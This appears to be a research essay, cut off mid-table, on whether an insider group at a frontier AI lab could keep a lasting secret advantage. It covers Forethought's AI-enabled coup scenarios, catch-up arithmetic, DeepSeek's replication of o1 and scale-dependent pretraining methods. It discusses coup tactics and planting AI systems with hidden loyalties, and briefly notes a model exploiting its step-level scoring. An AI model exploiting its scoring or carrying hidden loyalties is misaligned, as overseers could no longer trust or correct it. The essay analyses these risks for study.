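# Which Secret AI Advantages a Small Group Inside a Lab Could Keep After Disclosure

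## What a small group inside an AI lab could keep to itself

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. They use new models internally before selling them, often for months, and keep many of their methods private, so some of their people can at times do things with AI that nobody outside can. An insider group (a few people, such as executives or officials, with privileged access to a lab's models, methods or computers) might use that position to gain political or economic power. Could secret techniques alone give such a group a lasting edge, or would it also need computing power that rivals cannot soon match?

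How others could respond to the group's advantage depends on whether it comes from a technique or from a very large number of chips. A leak, a departing engineer or a rival's own discovery may end an advantage that comes from a technique. If the advantage comes from the chips, a rival can read a full description of the technique and still be unable to use it.

### Forethought's argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that outperforms top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power: weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. If everyone had such AI, they reason, different actors could keep one another in check. The danger they describe comes from exclusive access, where a few people use AI capabilities that nobody outside their group has. They expect access to narrow first to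 fewer AI projects and then to fewer people within each project.

Davidson and colleagues expect fewer AI projects, and their first reason is cost. They cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. Spending has climbed steeply since they wrote. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its *Data Insights* series that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's overview of who uses AI chips. Davidson and colleagues also think the first lab to automate AI research could quickly pull away from the others, and that a government might merge the leading projects into one.

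A project that got ahead might stay ahead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotaging them. It could also withhold its models. Labs already use models internally for months before release, and Forethought warns that once AI speeds up research, "a delay of months could represent an enormous capabilities gap".

Within a project, senior people could use their authority to get more access to AI than their colleagues have. Labs will probably restrict dangerous capabilities even from their own staff, but a chief executive could demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity, and a head of state on grounds of national security. Senior people also influence how a lab divides its computing power and can steer more of it to their own projects. Today many researchers need the best models to do their jobs. If AI takes over those jobs, labs will no longer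 have that reason to give wide access, and many of the people who might have noticed something wrong will be gone.

Davidson is more cautious about what exclusive access would achieve by itself. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview, he said that AI companies have exclusive access by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in development to get it. Asked whether a head of state could carry out a coup with exclusive access alone, he called it "a lot less clear". He thought the most obvious use would be to get advice on placing loyal AI systems throughout the government and the military. That would give the group an advantage that no longer depended on exclusive access.

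Some of Forethought's reasons for a lasting lead, such as rising costs and chip purchases, concern machines rather than know-how. Delayed release protects a lead only while rivals cannot build the same thing themselves. A head start in automated research depends partly on know-how and partly on the chips that run the automated researchers. The evidence on machines does not all point towards one dominant project. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and SpaceX now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a well-funded rival has places to look for computing power.

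### What a rival gains by learning the method

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, the model learns to predict text and other data. Post-training then makes this base model useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Both stages use compute, the computing power needed to train or run AI, which researchers measure in operations (FLOP), chip-hours or money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, though more compute in pretraining continues to help. A valuable secret could therefore involve either stage.

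To carry out a training method, a lab needs its recipe, meaning the algorithm, the data, the settings and the order of the steps. Disclosure is any way rivals learn about the method: publication, a leak, staff who change employers, inference from a model's outputs or independent rediscovery. Some disclosures reveal very little. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, note that competitors may simply learn that something is possible and focus their efforts accordingly. Staff who change employers probably reveal more. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, felt sure that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models still used the transformer, the standard design for language models since 2017, because word of anything totally different would have got out. This is an impression about the broad design, and Filan allowed that labs probably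 do keep secrets about exactly how they do some things.

What disclosure is worth depends on which costs it spares the rival. A lab pays a search cost to discover a method, which covers small trial runs, ideas that fail and models it never releases. It pays a training cost to apply the method to a model, and a running cost whenever the finished model does any work. Disclosure removes mainly the search cost. A rival who has the recipe can skip the failed ideas but must still train a model and then find the chips to run it. (A thief who took the trained model itself would escape the training cost as well, though not the running cost.)

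Searching for what works is expensive. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. They found a similar pattern in the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs accounted for 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. They observe that a competitor who learned what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost.

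The saving is probably smaller than the tenfold that the OpenAI figure implies. The other 90% of the money also paid for basic research and for synthetic data, which models generate for use in training, and a rival with the recipe would still need data and some trial runs of its own. The figure is also uncertain because Epoch AI derived OpenAI's total from press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year.

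The same data allow a rough test of the idea. If followers learn from leaders, they should spend less compute on search and a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not. Without MiniMax's Hailuo models, whose training compute is especially uncertain, its share drops to about 12% too. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

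Running costs get less attention, but they are large. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024 on running its models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on this in 2025, against $4.1 billion on research and development. An insider group might care about this cost more than an ordinary business does, because Forethought's scenarios involve millions of AI systems working in parallel, and every one of them occupies chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on several benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year, but at any given moment, the party with more chips can still run more copies.

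### How long is long enough

An advantage survives disclosure if rivals who know about it still cannot match it within the time that matters. A capability is compute-bound if a rival who knows the method still needs a great deal of compute to match it.

An insider group attempting a coup might need a decisive advantage in hacking or persuasion only for the days in which people decide whom to obey. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. Davidson draws his explanation from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a bloodbath, so the plotters' main task is to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. A minority can do this if the majority does not know what it thinks.

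Other routes take longer. To get loyal AI systems into an army, the group would have to get through procurement, testing and political opposition, and it would want to keep its advantage throughout. Building weapons in secret requires factories. Davidson also told AXRP that having a second, separate lab would provide much of the available protection, since the two labs' systems could audit each other for hidden loyalties. On that view, the most important date is when the first comparable rival arrives, which may be well before the technique is common knowledge.

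### Putting a lead into numbers

A secret technique and a stock of chips are hard to compare without a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) proposed one for post-training improvements, called the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers train a model with compute *C*, apply the improvement and record the performance. They then estimate *C′*, the compute needed to reach the same performance without the improvement. The gain is *C′* divided by *C*, so if the old method needs three times the compute to match the new one, the gain is three.

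Efficiency gains of this kind lead to the idea of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

By this measure, a lab that doubles its chips makes the same progress as one that finds a twofold improvement in method. The measure works only if the old method could eventually match the new one given enough compute, so it has no value for a capability that the old method never reaches. Some methods also help more at larger scale, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains, so a single number describes them badly. There is also too little public data to work out a reliable trend for post-training, where many recent gains have been made.

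With those reservations, consider an illustrative case. An insider group and a rival start with equal physical compute and the same public methods. The group also has a secret technique with a compute-equivalent gain of three. Suppose that the rival's methods improve threefold a year, that its compute stays constant and that the group itself stands still. The time the rival needs to catch up is

months to match = 12 × log(size of the lead) ÷ log(rival's yearly growth)

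which gives 12 months for a threefold lead and threefold growth.

If the secret leaks after four months, the rival no longer has to close the gap through its own research and needs only the time to retrain. Epoch AI estimated that the training run for GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, lasted between 90 and 165 days. At that pace, the lead would end seven to nine and a half months after it began. It could end sooner if the secret concerned only post-training, because the rival could apply the secret to a base model it already had.

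The same secret, which triples the group's efficiency, gives no lead over a rival with three times the compute. An insider group that could use only a third of its lab's chips would therefore have no lead over another lab of the same size.

The threefold rate is a common assumption. *The Price of Progress* arrives at about the same figure for algorithmic efficiency, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses it, and gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 but would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. The choice of rate matters a good deal, and other estimates differ widely. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold a year. One researcher's best guess, in an essay for Epoch AI, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold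 to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its sixtyfold estimate on the cheapest models to reach each level of capability.

| Yearly improvement in the rival's methods | Where the rate comes from | Months a threefold secret lasts without a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Bengio and colleagues, low end | 19 |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 12 |
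| 6× | Bengio and colleagues, high end | 7 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 6 |
| 60× | MIRI | 3 |

An undisclosed secret would probably keep its value longer than the shortest times suggest. Researchers measured these rates while methods were leaking and companies were copying one another, so some of the measured progress came from disclosure. A rival that had to work alone might be slower.

By contrast, disclosure would not change how long a lead in physical compute lasts. Suppose the group had no secrets but had ten times its rival's compute, and the rival's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024. If the group added no compute, the rival would catch up in about 30 months. If methods also improved threefold a year and only the rival adopted them, it could catch up in about 14 months. But a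 leader can normally adopt published methods as easily as anyone else, in which case the rival would still need about 30 months.

Because real leaders keep growing, the time a rival needs to catch up depends on the ratio of the two growth rates. If both grow 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If spending translated directly into compute, a rival that started at a tenth of the leader's size and grew at Anthropic's rate, while the leader grew at OpenAI's, would still take eight years to catch up.

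The same correction applies to the secret. If the group adds every published improvement to its own technique and the gains multiply, the rival's ordinary progress never closes the threefold gap, so the lead is open-ended instead of lasting 12 months. It still ends when the rival learns or rediscovers the technique and retrains, however fast the group's methods have improved, unless the group has found another secret by then. A group that kept finding new techniques faster than rivals learned the old ones could stay ahead for years, even if each secret lasted only a few months.

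## How DeepSeek matched OpenAI's secret reasoning method in four months

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first "reasoning model", without disclosing how it had trained the model. A reasoning model works through a problem at length in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. On January 20, 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and published its training method.

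The 130 days are only a rough measure of OpenAI's lead. OpenAI's staff had the method for some time before the public heard of it, and they also had a model that was far better at mathematics than the one on sale. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, o1-preview averaged 45% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for strong high-school students, while the unreleased full o1 averaged 74%. On the other hand, DeepSeek compared R1 with a version of o1 dated December 17, so R1 arrived only 34 days after the model it matched.

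### What OpenAI had revealed

The announcement explained in general terms that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. Scores rose smoothly as the company used more compute for this training, and they also rose when the model spent longer on each answer. The model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when it was stuck. OpenAI also published several chains of thought as examples.

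OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the way it scored the model's attempts. It showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training on reasoning it had paid to produce.

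Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, an early analysis in an AI newsletter, called the amount of published information substantial, but that information was still compatible with very different methods. Interconnects had guessed that OpenAI rewarded each step of the reasoning and ran a search while the model was answering, but came to doubt this in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained the model on step-by-step reasoning written by people. *o1 a technical primer*, on the Alignment Forum, weighed four hypotheses.

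DeepSeek tried some of the same ideas and they failed, while the method that worked was simpler than most of the guesses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model to reward individual reasoning steps. It was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and the reasoning model learned to exploit the scoring. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game.

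The news about o1 showed that reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth a serious investment and that a lab should let the model write at length, but DeepSeek still had to do part of the search itself. It is hard to say how much the news helped, because DeepSeek was already close. Its researchers had published their main algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out.

Other labs were close too. The Qwen team at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, released a reasoning model called QwQ-32B-Preview before the end of 2024, and it scored 50% on the AIME in DeepSeek's comparison. The full QwQ-32B followed in March 2025. The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published *Kimi k1.5: Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs* in the same month as R1. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that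 Anthropic, DeepSeek and many other companies had found large gains from this kind of training.

These dates may be so close together because OpenAI's announcement sent everyone in the same direction, or because the ingredients were already public and several teams would have combined them anyway. The difference matters for an insider group, which would presumably announce nothing. If the announcement was the main cause, silence could have kept the method secret for much longer than 130 days, but otherwise it would have made little difference.

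### How the training works

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, its own pretrained model, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It used this model to make R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to imitate.

The training problems had answers that a computer could check. DeepSeek's collection included about 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems and 15,000 logic problems. It excluded mathematical proofs because the team could not easily check whether a proof was correct.

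At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps. Fixed rules determined the rewards. A math answer had to match the known answer, a program had to pass its tests, and each solution had to keep its reasoning and its final answer in separate marked sections. DeepSeek chose not to use another neural network as a judge for these rewards, because a model in training can find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

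An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns these rewards into changes to the model. It compares each solution with the other solutions to the same problem and gives it a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and earn 1 point each, while the other 12 earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one solution were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model, and it penalises drift from a reference copy,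 which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

When all 16 solutions are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The base model must therefore solve a problem at least occasionally to learn from it. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16. If it succeeds once in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%, and most of the compute spent on that problem is wasted.

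GRPO was probably not essential. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), does the same job but needs much more memory and compute because it also trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict rewards. When DeepSeek compared the two on a mathematics test with a smaller model, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO once the researchers had carefully tuned its settings.

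### R1's results beside o1's

During training, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's solutions also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had not trained it on demonstrations of this behaviour, although V3-Base's training data included a great deal of mathematical reasoning from the web.

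R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added several stages for R1. It first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning again with a small reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model wrote many new solutions, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. These supplied about 600,000 reasoning examples for another round of training, alongside 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing and translation. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning also covered helpfulness and harmlessness.

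| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

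R1 and o1 were level on the AIME, differing by less than a tenth of one question per exam. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed somewhat. R1 did worse at editing code and much worse at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, DeepSeek's V3 model had scored 24.9% before the reasoning training, which added only about five points. Models learn facts mostly in pretraining, where OpenAI was probably still ahead. DeepSeek had caught up on a method for reasoning, but not on everything that went into o1.

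Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had copied o1's outputs, but gave no details. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers deny that R1 learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that V3-Base learned from web pages that included answers written by those models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not be completely sure, but thought other labs' replications showed that the recipe was probably good enough without such help.

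DeepSeek also applied the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model from August 2024 that could not have learned from o1, which was not out yet. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the standard version. This is good evidence that the method works without o1's outputs, but weaker evidence about R1 itself, which scored much higher, at 79.8%.

An insider group could close this route by never letting outsiders query its model. OpenAI was selling o1, so it could only hide the raw reasoning.

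### What the copy cost

DeepSeek put the cost of the added reasoning training at $294,000 in the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. This covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating training examples took 5,000. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million hours for the V3 base model, or $5.576 million at the same rent. The reasoning training therefore added about 5% to the cost of the base model.

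The number of GPU hours is plausible, though many people doubted that V3 could have been so cheap. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated about 2.5 million GPU hours from the size of the model and its training data. But DeepSeek did make V3 unusually efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips and performed about as well as V3 or worse.

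Neither figure includes the cost of finding a method that worked. The V3 report says its figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 breakdown omits failed experiments and preparatory runs on a 30-billion-parameter model. Both figures also leave out salaries and the compute needed to serve the finished model to users, and they price the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that the company had 50,000 Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion.

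DeepSeek therefore spent far more than $6 million in total to get to R1. But the published figures are a reasonable floor on the costs of a rival that already has the recipe and can rent the chips.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours and R1 for another 80 hours, less than twelve days altogether. The rest of the 130 days went on other things, probably including V3 itself, which Amodei believed DeepSeek had trained in November and December. Once the recipe was public, a competent rival with V3-Base and 512 chips might have needed only a few weeks.

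### Copies on a small budget

Within weeks of R1's release, academics were producing reasoning models for less than the price of a laptop. TinyZero, a project by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The training cost under $30, and the model learned to check and revise its attempts. This reproduced the central effect of R1-Zero, but only in one narrow game, so the model could not replace R1.

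In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 problems with worked solutions, in 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The resulting model, s1, beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. But the worked solutions came from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models, so s1 depended on a lab that had already worked out how to build a reasoning model. It also started from a strong model that Alibaba had paid to pretrain.

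Both projects show that the basic idea needs little compute, so it would be hard to keep other people from trying it. They provide little evidence about what it would cost to match o1 in every area.

### Who could have copied o1

R1 suggests that a secret post-training method is cheap to copy, though perhaps only for labs that already have a strong base model. Soon after R1 came out, Amodei wrote that several companies could now build models like it "as long as they’re starting from a strong pretrained model". He guessed that producing R1 from V3 had been "probably very cheap", and the figure DeepSeek published in September proved him right. Amodei was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, which gave him a reason to stress what chips contribute, but DeepSeek's own experiments support his point about the base model.

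DeepSeek first tried its method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their solutions became longer and more repetitive, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The researchers saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Even among these larger models, the choice of base model made a big difference. After more than 10,000 steps of similar training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47% on the AIME, whereas R1-Zero reached 77.9%. Size is not the only factor, since Qwen2-Math-7B did improve. It specialized in mathematics and could presumably solve enough problems at the outset to earn rewards it could learn from.

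The reply is correct, but the need for a strong base model excluded fewer rivals than one might expect. V3 was already on a par with OpenAI's general models in this area. V3-Base started at 15.6% on the AIME, while OpenAI reported between 9% and 12% for GPT-4o, the model it compared with o1. DeepSeek had released V3 openly in December 2024, so from then on a rival could download the base model and rent 512 chips instead of pretraining its own model.

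Starting from scratch would have required more machines and more time. V3's pretraining took just under two months on 2,048 chips. If the data were ready and nothing went wrong, the whole sequence would take someone with both recipes about ten weeks of computing, which is still less than the 130 days DeepSeek took.

Commentators disagreed about whether a shortage of chips had held DeepSeek back. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to find efficient methods. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), replied that scarcity also limits how many experiments a lab can run. They pointed out that DeepSeek had bought a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the export controls began, and that its founder called the chip embargo the company's main constraint. They also noted that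 a lab with more chips can apply DeepSeek's discoveries at a larger scale. Lin and Heim's argument is more convincing, because if a shortage of chips were an advantage on balance, the labs with the fewest chips would be in the lead. Still, DeepSeek clearly had enough chips to copy o1.

DeepSeek could match OpenAI partly because nobody was yet spending much on reinforcement learning. Amodei wrote that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and he expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as companies scaled the training up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Labs have since increased this spending enormously, so R1's cost is a poor guide to what copying a reasoning model would cost today.

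For an insider group, the base model matters more than the secrecy of the method. Secrecy gave OpenAI little advantage over a rival with a comparable base model, and by early 2025 anyone could download one. A group whose technique worked only on a base model that no rival could match would be in a much stronger position, even after a leak.

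## Published pretraining methods that help most when compute is plentiful

A lab can publish a pretraining method in full and still gain more from it than most readers do, because some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The transformer is the best-studied example. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 Google paper that introduced it, explained how it worked and described models that were all trained on one machine with eight GPUs, so a university could have copied them. But labs that later trained with thousands of times as much compute gained much more from the design.

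If most valuable methods worked best with plentiful compute, an insider group with a large cluster would lose less of its advantage through disclosure. Small rivals would gain little from a leak, and only a rival with a similar cluster would get the full benefit.

### How the transformer's advantage grows

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, turned the compute-equivalent gain from a single number into a function of compute, f(C). If a lab needs compute C to reach some level of performance with the old method, it needs only C ÷ f(C) with the new one. A method is scale-independent if f(C) is the same at every scale, such as 3, and scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C, in which case the method's value depends on how much compute the user has.

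The team, based at MIT, compared the transformer with its predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time and carries a kind of summary forward. They measured performance by loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower loss is better. For both designs, loss fell along a power law:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the team's estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. A is a constant for each design, and α measures how quickly extra compute lowers the loss. The LSTM had an α of 0.067 and a modern transformer had 0.093. Setting the two losses equal gives f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

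To reach a loss of 5.3, which a transformer could reach with about 10¹⁵ operations, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the curves to the compute leading labs used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

Most other improvements did much less. The team ran ablations, which swap one component for an older version to see how much it contributes, on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Rotary position encoding, which encodes where each word is in the text, gave a gain of 1.44. The AdamW optimizer, a rule for adjusting the model's parameters, gave 1.67 over an older rule. A newer activation function gave 1.17, and changing the learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

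These gains also overlapped. Based on the separate tests, undoing four of the improvements together should have made the transformer 3.55 times less efficient, but the measured difference was only 1.33 times. The team compares this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. An insider group with several small secrets would probably have a smaller lead than it would calculate by multiplying the gains from each one.

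### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Another large gain came from changing how labs divided their compute. A lab can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that labs should increase both at similar rates, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. With a hundred times as much compute, a lab following the Kaplan rule would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would train a model 8 times as large on 12.5 times as much text.

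Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change without testing it experimentally. Assuming the DeepMind team's loss formula was correct, they worked out how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes. Their equation gives a gain of 1.2 for a training run of 10²⁰ operations, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. Anyone could read about Chinchilla, but by this estimate it would have saved a small lab only about 17% of its compute on a run of 10²⁰ operations, compared with 94% for a lab planning a run of 10²⁴.

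Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT team could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute. Two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule, contributed factors of 352 and 3.7, while the scale-independent improvements together contributed only 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the team compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of the total.

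Small labs saw much less progress. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the team thinks algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, less than hardware did.

A secret would last longer against a rival whose compute stayed constant. Some of the measured progress came from labs using more compute, so such a rival would improve more slowly than the usual estimate of threefold a year. At 20-fold per decade, it would take about 44 months to close a threefold gap, instead of 12. That slower rate is for tiny models, which no serious rival trains, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between. Existing estimates of yearly progress can't determine it, because they generally assume that gains are the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, leaves a direct test of that assumption to future work.

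### How far to trust the numbers

The transformer's advantage almost certainly grows with scale, but its size at large scales is very uncertain. The MIT team's largest model in these runs had about 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. To reach 2023 compute levels, the team extended its curves to roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM. Ho, writing for Epoch AI about an earlier version of the study, called an extrapolation of this length heroic. That version, which Forethought also relied on, estimated a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, partly because it extended the curves even further.

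Small errors in α matter a great deal over such a distance. When the team made the difference between the two values of α 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. A better-tuned LSTM might also have held up better, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs.

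*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on an AI forum, objects that the team tested only six innovations when the field has produced more than forty. The team also surveyed published results for other innovations and estimated that they added less than a factor of ten at small scales. But the study covers work only up to 2023, so it misses much of what distinguishes DeepSeek-V3 and later models.

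Better data may also explain some of the progress. Ho thinks labs get a large part of their efficiency from carefully filtered and synthetic text. The MIT team had only estimates from other papers for this kind of data. Data would be harder to copy after a leak than an algorithm, because a rival who learns what a good dataset contains still has to collect or generate it.

Pretraining loss is only one measure of a model. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but found no comparable measurements.

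### Mixture-of-experts models

The MIT team treated mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed gain of at most twofold, which may be too low. An ordinary dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. A lab can therefore add parameters without adding much computation per token.

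Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, to see how the advantage over dense models changes with scale. They tuned the learning rate, batch size and amount of data for each compute budget so that poor settings wouldn't distort the comparison. The advantage grew with compute in every design they tested.

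"Towards Greater Leverage" used training runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations to predict that, at 10²² operations, a dense model would need more than seven times as much computation to match a well-designed mixture-of-experts model. It tested this by training a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active at a time, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the computation. This is stronger evidence than the LSTM extrapolation because the prediction was tested at a larger scale than the runs it was based on. However, one pair of models cannot show how quickly the gain grows beyond that scale. Forethought also cites another study that found a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ operations.

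Other research suggests that the benefit of mixture-of-experts models does not grow with scale. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Clark and colleagues in which the benefit of routing shrank as models grew. But that study used fixed datasets, and larger models usually need more data to make good use of their size. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that under some conditions adding experts mainly changes the constant in the power law, not the exponent, so the gain would be much the same at every scale.

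### Methods that help small labs

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, divides methods into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. The compute-dependent group includes the transformer, with an estimated gain of 20 to 50, and mixture-of-experts models, with 7 to 11. The compute-independent methods gave smaller gains, such as about 1.7 each for rotary position encoding and layer normalization, which keeps the values inside a network within a steady range.

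The team then trained small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at two sizes. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Group | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
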